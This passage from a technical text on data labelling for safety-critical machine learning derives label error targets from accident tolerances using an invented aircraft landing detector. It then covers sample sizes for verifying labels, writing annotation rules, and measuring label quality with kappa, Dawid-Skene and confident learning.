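Targets for models are easier to find than targets for labels. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report for EASA, aimed for a 10 per cent word error rate in transcribing air traffic control speech and 95 per cent accuracy in detecting aircraft damage. Setting a label target takes further steps, which Banks and Ashmore's landing detector can illustrate. The figures that follow are invented.

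Suppose the unmanned aircraft extends its ground spoilers and starts braking when the model's output changes to "landed". If the model misses a touchdown, the aircraft brakes late and may run off the end of the strip. The engineers count errors per landing, not per sensor reading. A touchdown counts as missed if the model's output is still "airborne" one second after the wheels touch, and its label counts as wrong if the label is still "airborne" at that point.

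The safety assessment allows one overrun from this cause per million landings. Most strips are long enough for late braking to do no harm, so only one missed touchdown in 50 would end in an overrun. The whole system can therefore miss one touchdown in 20,000. A remote pilot watches every landing and can start the braking by hand, but fails to do so in time once in 100 cases. Automatic detection can therefore miss one touchdown in 200, or 0.5 per cent.

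The engineers reserve 0.1 percentage points of that allowance for sensor and computer failures, which leaves 0.4 per cent for the model. The model would miss some touchdowns even with perfect labels, because the training data are finite and some touchdown readings resemble those from flight. The engineers set aside half of the 0.4 per cent for those misses, so wrong labels may cause misses in no more than 0.2 per cent of landings.

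The target for the labels should not be 0.2 per cent, because a model can turn partial mislabelling into complete failure. If 60 per cent of touchdowns on wet grass have the wrong label, the ideal model gives all of them a landing probability of 0.40. With a warning threshold of 0.5, it misses every one, including the 40 per cent with correct labels.

There is a limit to this amplification. At a threshold of 0.5, the ideal model misses a kind of touchdown only if at least half of its labels are wrong. If the missed-positive rate is *m* overall, such kinds can make up at most 2*m* of all touchdowns, because otherwise they would contain more wrong labels than the whole dataset does. For a general threshold *h* and a false-positive label rate *f*, the same reasoning gives

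- misses caused by labels ≤ *m* / (1 − *h*), and
- false alarms caused by labels ≤ *f* / *h*.

With *h* = 0.5 and an allowance of 0.2 per cent, *m* can be at most 0.1 per cent. This assumes that the readings would otherwise leave no doubt about the answer, and that training gets close to the ideal model. If the readings are ambiguous, fewer wrong labels are enough to push the output below the threshold.

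The target is much stricter than necessary if the errors are random. A missed-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, spread evenly over all touchdowns, would lower the ideal output from 1 to 0.999 and cause no misses. But a team rarely knows in advance that its errors are random, and a worst-case target protects the team if they aren't.

#### Separate targets for separate dangers

A false "landed" output in flight is more dangerous. Spoilers that extend just above the ground would drop the aircraft onto the strip, and no remote pilot could react in time. The engineers tolerate one such crash per ten million landings and assume that half of all false "landed" outputs in flight would cause a crash. They add a separate radio altimeter that locks the spoilers until the aircraft is on the ground, and estimate that the lock fails once in 10,000 landings.

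| Step | Missed touchdown | False "landed" in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents tolerated | 1 per million landings | 1 per 10 million landings |
| Errors that would cause an accident without a backup | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 |
| Failures of the backup | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Detection errors tolerated | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Share for sensors and computers | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share for the model | 0.4% | 0.1% |
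| Part of the model's share for label errors | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Maximum label error rate | 0.1% | 0.025% |

The limits for the two classes differ by a factor of four. A single requirement that "99.9 per cent of labels must be correct" would be too lax for the more dangerous error.

The altimeter lock accounts for most of the second result. Without it, the tolerable rate of false outputs would be two in ten million. Halving that rate three times, for the sensors, other causes and the amplification, would leave a label error rate of one in 40 million, which nobody could verify. Without the lock, the detector would probably also be too critical for the first issue of ED-324 to cover. Setting a label target therefore partly means changing the system until it can tolerate labels of achievable quality.

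Lowering the threshold to *h* = 0.25 reduces the worst-case factor for misses from 2 to 1.33 but raises the factor for false alarms from 2 to 4. A team that did this to catch more touchdowns would have to halve its limit for airborne readings labelled "landed".

The least reliable figures are the failure rates of the backups, because a backup may fail in the same conditions as the model. If the remote pilot fails ten times as often at night, detection must miss no more than 0.05 per cent of night landings. That is less than the 0.1 per cent already reserved for the sensors and computers, so even perfect labels would not be enough. The operator would have to improve the pilot's view or stop landing at night.

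#### A stricter target for the test set

Wrong labels in the test set can hide the model's misses. Suppose the test set contains 2,000 touchdowns, and the team wants 95 per cent confidence that the model misses fewer than 0.4 per cent of touchdowns. With three misses, the upper limit on the true miss rate is 0.39 per cent and the model passes, but with four, the limit is 0.46 per cent and it fails. If the fourth missed touchdown is wrongly labelled "airborne", the model's output matches the label, so the miss isn't counted and the model passes.

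One wrong label among 2,000 is an error rate of 0.05 per cent, which would be acceptable in the training set but can reverse the test result. The sensible target here is no known errors, with every touchdown in the test set checked. Looser performance requirements allow more label errors. For a damage detector with the MLEAP target of 95 per cent accuracy, wrong labels on 1 per cent of the test images could hide a fifth of the tolerated errors.

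If money is short, test labels should come first. An accurately labelled test set reveals misses whether they come from bad training labels, too little data or a poor choice of model. Training labels still need their own quality target, because a test set of 2,000 touchdowns may contain no examples of an unusual kind that is mislabelled in the training data.

### How many labels to check

To verify a target, a team draws labels at random and checks them against a more accurate source, such as high-speed video of the wheels. If the true error rate is *r*, the probability that all *n* labels in the sample are correct is (1 − *r*)^*n*. When the team finds no errors, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is the value of *r* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. For small *r*, that is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

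To show that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the team therefore has to check about 3,000 and find no errors. The limit of 0.025 per cent for airborne readings requires about 12,000. If the team plans to tolerate some errors, the sample has to be larger:

| Wrong labels allowed in the sample | Labels to check for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,760 |

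The team should choose a row before it starts. If it checks 3,000 labels, finds one error, and carries on to 4,750, it has given itself two chances to pass, so its confidence is a little below 95 per cent.

The smallest sample also often fails good datasets. If the true error rate is 0.02 per cent, a fifth of the target, a sample of 3,000 labels has a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one error, which is enough to fail. With 7,760 labels and three errors allowed, the same dataset passes about 93 per cent of the time. A team that expects a few scattered errors may save time by planning the larger check.

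The labels in the sample also have to be reasonably independent. A sample of 3,000 readings from ten landings is closer to ten observations than to 3,000, because one wrong touchdown time mislabels a whole run of readings. Sampling one touchdown from each flight avoids this. Labels from different flights may still share a fault if the same contractor or the same version of a labelling rule produced them.

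#### Finding missed positives

The 3,000 labels have to come from the class that matters. If one case in 1,000 is positive, 3,000 labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would include only about three positives. The landing detector's team can find positives easily because every completed flight contains a touchdown, which they can look for on the video.

Many operational records don't allow this, because the missed positives are scattered among the cases labelled negative. For example, a missed-positive rate of 10 per cent would leave about 86 of SafeOPS's Munich go-arounds among the flights labelled as landings. To rule out a rate that high, analysts would have to view about 7,600 of those flights, chosen at random, and find no go-around. A rate of 0.1 per cent would correspond to less than one missed flight, so random sampling could not confirm it. Analysts would have to check every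 flight labelled as a landing that has a climb in its track, and this would be enough only if every go-around has a visible climb.

#### When the checkers make mistakes

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the check catches every wrong label. If reviewers catch only 80 per cent of them, the limit becomes 3/(0.8*n*), and the team needs to check 3,750 labels instead of 3,000. The team can measure the share that reviewers catch by planting known wrong labels among the ones under review.

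Planted errors are a good measure only if they resemble the real ones. If a camera on the left side of the strip can't film the right wheels, reviewers who use its footage will miss every early touchdown on the right. A second camera would correct this, but more labels would not.

### An average can conceal a dangerous group

A model may be unsafe even if its labels have been verified to meet the target error rate. Suppose that crosswind touchdowns on the shortest strips make up one landing in 2,000, and that all of them are labelled wrongly, so the model learns to miss them. The overall missed-positive rate is 0.05 per cent, well within the target. But on these strips, half of missed touchdowns would end in an overrun if the remote pilot failed to act, instead of one in 50. Multiplying 1/2,000 by 1/2 and by the pilot's 1/100 chance of failing to act gives 2.5 overruns per million landings,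 more than double the allowance for the whole system.

An audit of 3,000 touchdowns would include one or two of these on average, with a 22 per cent chance of including none. The flaw is in the derivation, which applied an average of one overrun per 50 misses to landings that differ greatly in danger.

Developers can respond by setting targets for groups as well as classes. They can draw some of these groups from the limits of the operational design domain, such as short strips, wet surfaces and strong crosswinds. Each group needs its own sample, so ten groups with a 0.1 per cent limit would take 30,000 checked labels. For a rare group, it may be easier to check every example.

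This only works for groups that somebody has thought of. An additional safeguard is to look for the cause of each wrong label as well as counting it. If a reviewer finds a mislabelled touchdown and traces it to the rule about two switches, the team should check every touchdown that the rule could have affected, even if the sample as a whole passed. A useful label quality objective therefore sets a maximum rate for errors with no known pattern and requires the removal of every error that shares an identified cause. The second requirement applies whatever the sample size, but the team needs good provenance records to meet it.

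### When nothing better than the labels exists

Checking labels requires a source more reliable than the labels themselves, and some fields don't have one. A camera can show when a wheel touched the ground, but experienced doctors may disagree about whether a patient had sepsis, even after reading the whole chart. If the doctors are wrong in 2 per cent of cases, their review can only show how often the labels agree with their answers, not that the labels have an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

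The FDA's approach is a reasonable starting point. The manufacturer uses the best available reference standard and reports its uncertainty. The safety argument then has to include that uncertainty. For example, somebody can verify that a model detects 98 per cent of the sepsis cases identified by three specialists, but not that it detects 98 per cent of all sepsis cases. Measures of agreement between the specialists can help to estimate how much the two detection rates might differ, but they don't reveal mistakes that all three make.

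Sometimes developers can avoid the difficulty by labelling something more measurable. For example, they can record the load on each leg of an aircraft with strain gauges during test flights and write a separate rule for how much load counts as a landing, instead of asking annotators whether the aircraft has "landed". Engineers can then check the measurement with instruments and dispute the rule openly. For sepsis, developers could label particular laboratory results. That risks replacing the condition with a proxy, so it is better suited to a tool that predicts those results than to one that claims to detect sepsis.

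Experts also have to judge whether a dataset is complete and representative. The MLEAP researchers tested methods of assessing these properties and concluded that all of them gave "fuzzy" information that needed rigorous expert analysis. Developers can still set objectives for these properties, but some of the evidence will be reasoned judgement instead of a statistical limit.

### When the budget sets the number

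In practice, a team may choose an error rate that it has the resources to verify and write the justification afterwards. This is tempting because verification is slow. If reviewing one landing on video takes ten minutes, 3,000 landings take 500 hours and 12,000 take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A target ten times stricter takes ten times as long to check. Full reviews can take even longer, as Larson and Leach found with their archive of scanned pages.

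A team may take cost into account when setting a label quality objective, as long as it revises the rest of the derivation to match. Suppose the team can afford to check only 600 touchdowns. If it finds no errors, the upper limit on the missed-positive rate is 0.5 per cent, and label errors could cause misses in up to 1 per cent of landings. Adding 0.2 per cent for the model's other misses and 0.1 per cent for sensors and computers gives 1.3 per cent, well above the 0.5 per cent the system can tolerate.

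The team could then improve the remote pilot's view and alarms until the pilot fails in no more than one case in 260, require longer strips so that only one missed touchdown in 130 would end in an overrun, or fund 2,400 more checks. Writing 0.5 per cent into the requirement while keeping the short strips and the same pilot arrangements is unacceptable. A reviewer could detect that substitution from the whole calculation but not from the DQR alone, so the safety assessment should include the calculation with the figure.

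## Writing labelling rules for annotators

A maximum label error rate is of little use until someone has decided which labels count as wrong. Gauerhof and colleagues required a correct label on every pedestrian in their images, but two careful annotators could still disagree about whether a worker digging up the road counts as a pedestrian. Annotation requirements are written rules that settle such questions in advance by specifying what annotators have to label, how, and how accurately.

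### From an intention to a rule

Suppose a team wants a car to detect pedestrians and asks annotators to draw a box around each one in street photographs. The annotators soon come across doubtful cases, such as someone pushing a bicycle, a child in a pushchair or a figure on a poster. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), which is based on interviews with people who work on data for self-driving cars, gives the example of guidelines so vague that annotators could not tell whether a construction worker was a pedestrian.

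Whether annotators should label a road worker as a pedestrian depends on what the car will do with the label. For emergency braking, the worker is a pedestrian, because the car must not hit either. For predicting where people will walk, a separate class may be better, since a worker might stay in one spot for an hour or step backwards into traffic. A team that hasn't decided can ask for a separate class, because merging it with "pedestrian" later takes a line of code, whereas splitting a class means looking at the images again.

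Finer classes are harder to get right, though. Högberg and colleagues describe a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74 per cent accuracy. When the investigators assigned the same pixels to five broader classes, a new model reached 92 per cent. Some of that gain is automatic, because confusing two types that now share a class no longer counts as an error. Whether five classes are enough depends on which distinctions matter for choosing a landing site.

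The rules also have to define where the edges of each object are. If a parked car hides the lower half of a pedestrian 20 metres away, one annotator might box only the visible half, while another boxes the whole body and guesses where the feet are. Some systems estimate distance by assuming that the bottom of the box touches the road. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and the bottom of the box is 0.9 metres up the pedestrian's body, such a system would place the pedestrian 50 metres away. Boxing the whole body avoids this mistake, but if the annotator places the feet 10 centimetres too high, the estimate is still 1.4 metres too far.

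If the rules tell annotators to leave doubtful objects unlabelled, a smudge that might be a person becomes an example of empty road, because training usually treats everything outside the boxes as background. To avoid this, many datasets let annotators mark a region as "ignore", which excludes it from both the loss and the test score. This is safer in training, but in testing it can remove the hardest cases from the count of misses. The team should at least report how many regions it ignored and how far away they were.

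The team must also decide what information annotators may use. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), which is about software that extracts information from text, recommends showing annotators only what the system will receive, so that the labels do not depend on information the system lacks. This is sensible for extracting facts from a document, but it would be dangerous for detecting pedestrians. If annotators see only the same glare-filled photograph as the model, they may overlook the same person, and the test will not record a miss. It would be better to let annotators use data from every available sensor and record separately whether the person is visible in the photograph.

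### What practitioners say goes wrong

Saeeda and colleagues held 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations. The companies included a carmaker, several of its suppliers and a firm that specialises in annotation. The researchers grouped the difficulties into five challenges:

- **Edge cases.** Rare or ambiguous situations came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. One participant called it contradictory to want guidelines that are concise and also cover every detail.
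- **Ambiguity.** Annotators interpret the same instruction differently. "Mark only visible parts", for example, leaves them to decide what counts as visible.
- **Changing requirements.** A team may add a new property partway through a project and have to send finished batches back for correction.
- **Inconsistency.** Different teams and suppliers work from different instructions, and a supervisor may change a label simply because they read the rule another way.
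- **Limited resources.** One participant described manual checks falling from 10 to 5 per cent of the labels. Another said that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly in the first place.

The recommendations from Saeeda and colleagues fall into three groups: settling legal, ethical and safety requirements early, improving the guidelines, and building quality checks into the process. A team would try its draft rules on a small batch and revise them where annotators struggled before labelling the rest. It would also add pictures and explain the reason for each rule. Annotators would have an expert to consult about unclear cases, and perhaps a bonus for accuracy so that they don't rush the difficult ones. Some of this advice conflicts, since adding edge cases to a guideline makes it harder to keep short. The paper presents the recommendations as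 a toolbox, from which a project picks the ones that address its worst problems.

They also trace how a flaw in the rules passes from the requirement to the annotation, the dataset and the system's behaviour. If the guidelines don't mention construction workers, for example, annotators might box only 40 out of every 100. If nothing in the images shows which annotator labelled them, a model with a threshold of 50 per cent can then learn to miss every worker, as in the earlier example of touchdowns on wet grass. The result may be worse if the guidelines tell annotators to leave workers out. The model can learn to treat a high-visibility jacket as evidence that its wearer is not a pedestrian, and then miss someone who wears one to walk home in the dark.

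The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners struggle with, but much weaker evidence of how much each problem matters. Nobody counted wrong labels or retrained a model after improving the rules. The number of interviews in which a problem came up is also a poor guide to how many labels it affects.

### Eighteen kinds of annotation error

A companion paper organises the problems into a taxonomy. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, list the same 20 participants and arrive at 18 error types under three headings:

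| Heading | Error types |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; privacy and compliance omissions; missing edge cases; selection bias; unsynchronised or uncalibrated sensors |
| Accuracy | Wrong class; badly drawn boxes; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; errors driven by bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators not knowing the purpose; misaligned hand-offs; limited review and logging; lack of shared standards; labels that don't line up across sensors |

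One project used a United States class list that did not include trams. In another, annotators approved labels suggested by software without really checking them. A participant warned against drawing boxes too small, because a car that underestimates an object's size may hit it.

Many of the 18 types are causes of wrong labels rather than wrong labels themselves. A missing feedback loop, for instance, can't be seen in an image. "Insufficient guidance" and "ambiguous instructions" are also nearly the same fault, though they are listed under different headings. The taxonomy would therefore be a poor way to count errors, because one badly drawn box around a pedestrian could belong to four or five types. It works better as a checklist for finding out why the box was wrong. Four senior practitioners who reviewed it saw it in much the same way, and one compared it to the catalogues of possible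 failures that safety engineers keep for mechanical parts.

The selection method favours common problems over dangerous ones. The researchers began with 64 candidate codes and dropped those mentioned three times or fewer. This rule might exclude a rare error that could kill someone. One reviewer suggested adding a matrix of severity and probability, and the researchers plan to add one.

### A template for annotation requirements

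In *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) propose two documents to prevent these errors. The people who need the data and the people who will label it fill in a "negotiation card" together before work begins. They then use a standard template to turn their agreement into individual rules.

The worked example is an emergency braking system for cities. It has to distinguish pedestrians from riders, partly because an e-scooter moves faster than someone walking. The card has six fields:

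| Field | Example of what the parties agree |
|---|---|
| System and model objectives | Missing any road user within 50 metres is a safety failure |
| Operational context and representation plan | At least 10 per cent of road users are in wheelchairs and 15 per cent on e-scooters |
| Ethical and legal constraints | Faces and number plates are blurred before annotators receive the images |
| Tooling, taxonomy and hand-off | Definitions of "pedestrian" and "rider"; weekly batches of 1,000 frames |
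| Quality assurance and feedback | A weekly audit of 10 per cent, and a weekly call about doubtful frames |
| Guideline governance | One owner approves changes, and every batch carries a version number |

Each rule then belongs to one of three scenario types. Standard scenarios cover ordinary cases, edge-case scenarios cover rare but valid ones, and exception scenarios cover images that annotators should flag instead of labelling normally. The rule for reflections in shop windows, lightly reworded, is an edge case:

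| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Robustness-1 |
| Scenario type | Edge case |
| Link to the card | Representation plan, which calls for images with glass shopfronts |
| Stimulus | A reflective surface shows an object with no physical counterpart in the 3D data |
| Context | Urban environment |
| Response | The annotator shall ignore the object |
| Rationale | Reflections create ghost targets, and the car brakes for nothing |
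| Acceptance criterion | A random audit finds no labels on reflections |

The template also has a field for a picture. The rationale is the most useful part, because an annotator who knows that the rule is meant to prevent false braking can work out what to do with a reflection in a puddle. Even so, the word "ignore" is ambiguous. The rationale implies that annotators should leave the reflection unlabelled, so that the model learns to treat it as background. If an annotator instead marked the reflection as an "ignore" region, it would be excluded from training and the model would learn nothing from it.

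The card would settle the argument about the construction worker, since it defines a pedestrian as any live person on foot, whether walking, running or standing. But someone who has fallen over in the road is neither on foot nor riding anything, so they belong to neither class. Under the card's rules, annotators must also flag accidents as sensitive and exclude them. Annotators who followed these rules literally would remove from the data some of the people an emergency braking system most needs to detect. Auditors using the same definitions would find nothing wrong. The example is simplified, but it shows that a precise, traceable and checkable rule can still be wrong.

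#### How the researchers evaluated it

Peng and colleagues compared DARS with the 18 error types and their 44 root causes. They judged that the card addresses 29 of the causes and the rule template 18, with some overlap, and that the two together address at least one cause of every error type. They concluded that many errors come from poor agreement about the task rather than careless work. They also acknowledged that DARS can't prevent fatigue, unstable tools or too much trust in automatic suggestions.

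This evaluation shows that DARS has a place to record an answer to most of the known problems, but not that people would write the right answer or that annotators would follow it. No annotator used DARS in the study, and nobody measured label errors with and without it. The evaluation is also partly circular, because the researchers knew the 18 error types when they designed the template, and two of them had helped write the taxonomy. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping may reflect their bias and that all the evidence comes from the car industry. They report positive informal feedback from industrial partners and plan to try DARS in real annotation projects.

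### When the rules change

Annotation rules nearly always change during a project. A version number on every batch shows which batches to revisit, as it does for labels assigned by software, but a team can't redo human labels by rerunning a program. If version 1.0 of the rules excluded construction workers and version 2.0 includes them, someone has to look through the older images again, because the existing labels don't show where the unboxed workers are. This is another reason to label people who are doubtful cases as a separate class from the start.

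Companies often don't keep such records. One participant interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem, and conflicts between versions had destroyed 15 per cent of one team's 3D annotations. Railways have similar difficulties. *A GitOps-Driven Annotation Catalog for Fully Automatic Railway Operations* (2026) describes managing, validating and versioning annotations as a severe challenge in industry, and proposes a catalogue that links the data to the version-control tools programmers already use.

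The decisions made before labelling begins are the easiest to lose. Zajac (2022), who studied how people design labels for medical datasets, notes that these choices often become invisible, so nobody can inspect them when a problem appears later. The version history should therefore start before the first batch and include rejected drafts and the reasons for rejecting them.

### When the annotators are the experts

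A radiologist or an experienced inspector may know more about the subject than whoever writes the rules. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021) found three patterns in labelling teams that included such experts. Broadly, a team can fix its categories before it starts (principled design), revise them in planned rounds (iterative design), or work them out as cases arise (improvisational design). Improvising may be the only option at first, when even the experts don't know what they will find. For a safety-critical dataset, the team should then relabel the early cases under the final rules, or the labels will partly depend on the order in which the experts saw the cases.

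Medical device inspection shows why expert knowledge is hard to write down. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) discusses devices in the highest risk class, such as stents, pacemakers and heart valves, for which human inspectors still do most of the visual checks. Conventional inspection software needs an exact definition of each defect, but inspectors often use partly subjective criteria that are easy for people to interpret and hard to program. A neural network avoids this problem by learning from images that experts have labelled.

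However, the inspectors' subjectivity carries over into the labels, where it is harder to question. Inspection standards for these devices call for objective acceptance criteria, approved in advance. A manufacturer that can't state its criterion for a human inspector will have trouble showing that a network has learned the right one. Zanon Diaz and colleagues suggest written labelling protocols and a record of the labelling methods, but their paper assesses the regulations and does not test either measure.

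Experts can also follow a sensible working habit that produces bad labels. *Deep Learning in the Wild* (Stadelmann, Amirian and colleagues, 2018) describes work on the inspection of balloon catheters, which doctors inflate inside the body. The inspectors looked at a series of images of each balloon as it rotated, and the team had to train them out of marking a defect only in the first image where it appeared. A person can easily follow the defect through the rest of the series, but the network processes each image separately. If a scratch is visible in five images and the inspector marks it in one, the other four go into the training set as sound. The team found that labels improved when everyone involved had a basic understanding of how the network learns.

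The inspectors also had knowledge that the engineers needed. A scratch along the length of the balloon is more dangerous than one around it, because it can make the balloon tear, with potentially fatal results. Engineers often create extra training images by rotating existing ones, and a 90-degree rotation would have made one kind of scratch look like the other.

Even a clear labelling rule can leave important defects unrecorded. For *Real-Time Surgical Instrument Defect Detection via Non-Destructive Testing* (2025), annotators worked from written definitions of every defect, and two experts and a neutral reviewer checked the labels. But each image got a single label, for its most prominent defect. If an instrument had an obvious stain and a fine crack, annotators could follow this rule correctly and record only the stain.

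### Can rules settle every case?

One person interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues thought unambiguous annotation requirements were impossible because "images are inherently ambiguous". Peng and colleagues are more hopeful, and argue that precise rules can replace many subjective decisions. They are partly discussing different problems. A rule can settle what to call a construction worker whom everyone can see clearly. But no definition of "pedestrian" will help annotators tell whether a dark shape 80 metres away is a person. A rule can make every annotator give the shape the same label, but the label may still be wrong.

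Some of that ambiguity comes from the equipment. Stadelmann and colleagues spent about half of a two-year project finding camera and lighting settings that showed the defects clearly. Annotators of street scenes can't improve a photograph, but they can check an unclear shape against other sensors or the next few frames, where it may be better lit.

The best evidence on how much instructions matter comes from *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022). In its experiment, 864 annotators outlined instruments in frames from keyhole surgery, using a short written guide, a longer one, or a longer one with pictures. The longer text made almost no difference. Compared with the longer text, the guide with pictures reduced severe errors, in which the outline missed the instrument completely, by a median of 34 per cent across five annotation providers.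 The improvement was mainly on difficult images. According to the team's later paper, the guide with pictures also had about twice as many words as the longer text, so the pictures may not account for all of the improvement.

This evidence supports investing in better rules, but about two thirds of the severe errors remained at the typical provider. The choice of annotators mattered more. Under the same conditions, the odds of a severe error were about 11 times lower for employees of annotation companies than for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Quality Assured*, that the annotation companies' internal reviews improved the outlines little or not at all, so checking afterwards was no substitute for good instructions.

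Written rules still leave borderline cases. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) sorted images of used machine parts into "OK" and "not OK". Light scratches and small, scattered pits were acceptable, but larger ones were not. When the researchers reviewed 635 images near the boundary, they changed 106 labels, or one in six. A limit in millimetres might have prevented some of those changes, but someone would have had to measure every pit.

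When the correct label is unclear, a team may do better to record the doubt than to force a decision. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) contrasts the usual practice of combining annotators' answers into a single truth with a newer approach that treats their differences as information. Disagreement among inspectors about a worn gear may show that the gear is close to the limit, whereas disagreement about how to label a construction worker means the team needs to fix the guidelines.

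## Measuring label quality and correcting labels

Disagreement between annotators is the cheapest evidence of label quality, because a team can measure it without knowing any of the right answers. It is also the weakest. Stronger evidence comes from sources that are less likely to repeat the labels' mistakes, but every method leaves some errors undetected. From weakest to strongest, the main ones are:

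| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | Two labels per example | A percentage or a kappa score | Mistakes both annotators make |
| Dawid and Skene's method | Several labels per example | Each annotator's error rates; a probability for each answer | Mistakes several annotators share |
| Confident learning | Labels and a model's predictions | A list of suspect labels | Mistakes the model has learned |
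| Search for missing labels | Labels and a detector's output | A ranked list of unlabelled objects | Objects the detector also misses |
| Expert adjudication | Experts and the available evidence | A decision on each example reviewed | Mistakes the experts share; examples they never receive |
| Independent measurement | Another instrument or a physical examination | A measured answer | Faults in the measurement; cases nobody measures |

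### Agreement between annotators

Suppose two inspectors look for cracks in the same 10,000 images of gears. Both report a crack in 1 per cent of the images, only the first does in another 1 per cent, only the second does in another 1 per cent, and neither does in the remaining 97 per cent. They agree on 98 per cent of the images. But each reports cracks in only 2 per cent of images, so if they chose at random at that rate, they would still be expected to agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.08 per cent.

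Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. For the two inspectors it is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. If cracks were common, and the inspectors agreed that there was a crack in 40 per cent of images instead of 1 per cent, with the same number of disputes, kappa would be about 0.96. For rare events, giving the raw counts also helps. At least one inspector reported a crack in 300 images, and both did in only 100 of those.

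Kappa doesn't show which inspector is right. If all 200 disputed images contain cracks, each inspector missed at least a third of the cracks. If none do, half of each inspector's crack reports were false alarms. Annotators can also agree and be wrong. If the lighting hides cracks on one side of every gear, both inspectors will miss them, and every shared mistake will raise their agreement.

### Estimating each annotator's error rates

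With more annotators, a team can estimate who is reliable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses the errors people make when compiling patient records. Its method estimates each person's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers.

The error rates and the true answers are both unknown, and each is needed to find the other. The method starts from a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a crowdsourcing company's software, describes them. The first step estimates each annotator's error rates from the current probabilities of the answers. The second uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every example. The steps repeat until the estimates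 stop changing.

Suppose the method has settled on these values for three inspectors, with cracks in 5 per cent of images:

| Inspector | Missed-positive rate | False-positive label rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.1% |
| B | 40% | 1% |
| C | 40% | 1% |

If only A reports a crack in an image, a majority vote would label the gear sound. The method instead compares the probabilities of two cases. The probability that the gear is cracked and only A reports a crack is 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.0078. The probability that the gear is sound and only A reports a crack is 0.95 × 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.0009. Given A's lone report, the probability of a crack is therefore 0.0078 / (0.0078 + 0.0009), or about 89 per cent. If only B reports a crack, the probability of a crack is about 2.5 per cent.

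Multiplying the rates is valid only if the inspectors' errors are independent given the true label. If B and C trained together and both mistake a certain kind of scratch for a crack, the method counts their matching labels as two separate pieces of evidence. It may then rate A, who labels the scratches correctly, as the unreliable one.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, proved that when reviewers share a lasting bias, a method that assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. In an invented example, a label has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and reviewers approve right labels 90 per cent of the time and wrong ones 20 per cent of the time. After four approvals, a calculation that assumes independence puts the label's chance of being right at 99.9 per cent. But if there is a 25 per cent chance that the reviewers share a bias that makes them approve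 this label as readily when it is wrong as when it is right, four approvals raise the probability only to 94 per cent, and no number of further approvals can raise it noticeably higher.

Yang and colleagues' system tracks both possibilities together and chooses whether to accept the label, ask for another review, get a fresh label or send the case for a final decision. In conditions where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, it reduced the expected loss from errors and checking costs by an average of 4.65 per cent, compared with a system that tracked the label's correctness and the bias separately. The gain is small, and the calculation requires an estimate of how likely a shared bias is. But even without the system, a team can apply the main lesson by switching to a different kind of check after a few approvals of the same kind.

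### Confident learning

A trained model's predictions can provide another check on every label with little extra work. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) turned this idea into a widely used method that needs only the existing labels and a model's predicted probabilities. The audits of public test sets discussed earlier used this method.

The predictions have to come from a model that did not train on the examples it is predicting, because it might otherwise have memorised their labels. The team can divide the data into four parts, train a model on three of them, use it to predict the labels in the fourth, and repeat this until every example has a prediction.

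The next step sets a threshold for each class. Suppose a dataset has 100 pump readings labelled "failing" and 900 labelled "healthy". The threshold for "failing" is the average probability of failure that the model gives to the 100 readings with that label, say 0.40. The threshold for "healthy", found the same way, might be 0.95. The method then counts each reading under the class whose threshold it reaches, or under the more probable class if it reaches both:

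| Existing label | Counted as failing | Counted as healthy | Reaches neither threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 57 | 3 | 40 |
| Healthy | 12 | 588 | 300 |

The 12 and the 3 are the suspected errors. Separate thresholds matter because the model usually assigns lower probabilities to the rarer class. A reading with a 0.45 probability of failure counts as failing, even though the model rates "healthy" as more likely, because 0.45 is high for readings labelled "failing".

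To estimate the total number of errors, the method scales each row up to include the readings that reached neither threshold. Of the 60 counted readings labelled "failing", 5 per cent look healthy, which suggests five errors among all 100 with that label. Of the 600 counted readings labelled "healthy", 2 per cent look failing, which suggests 18 errors among all 900. The estimated missed-positive rate is 18 / (18 + 95), or about 16 per cent. A team can then review the suspect labels, starting with those that differ most from the model's predictions.

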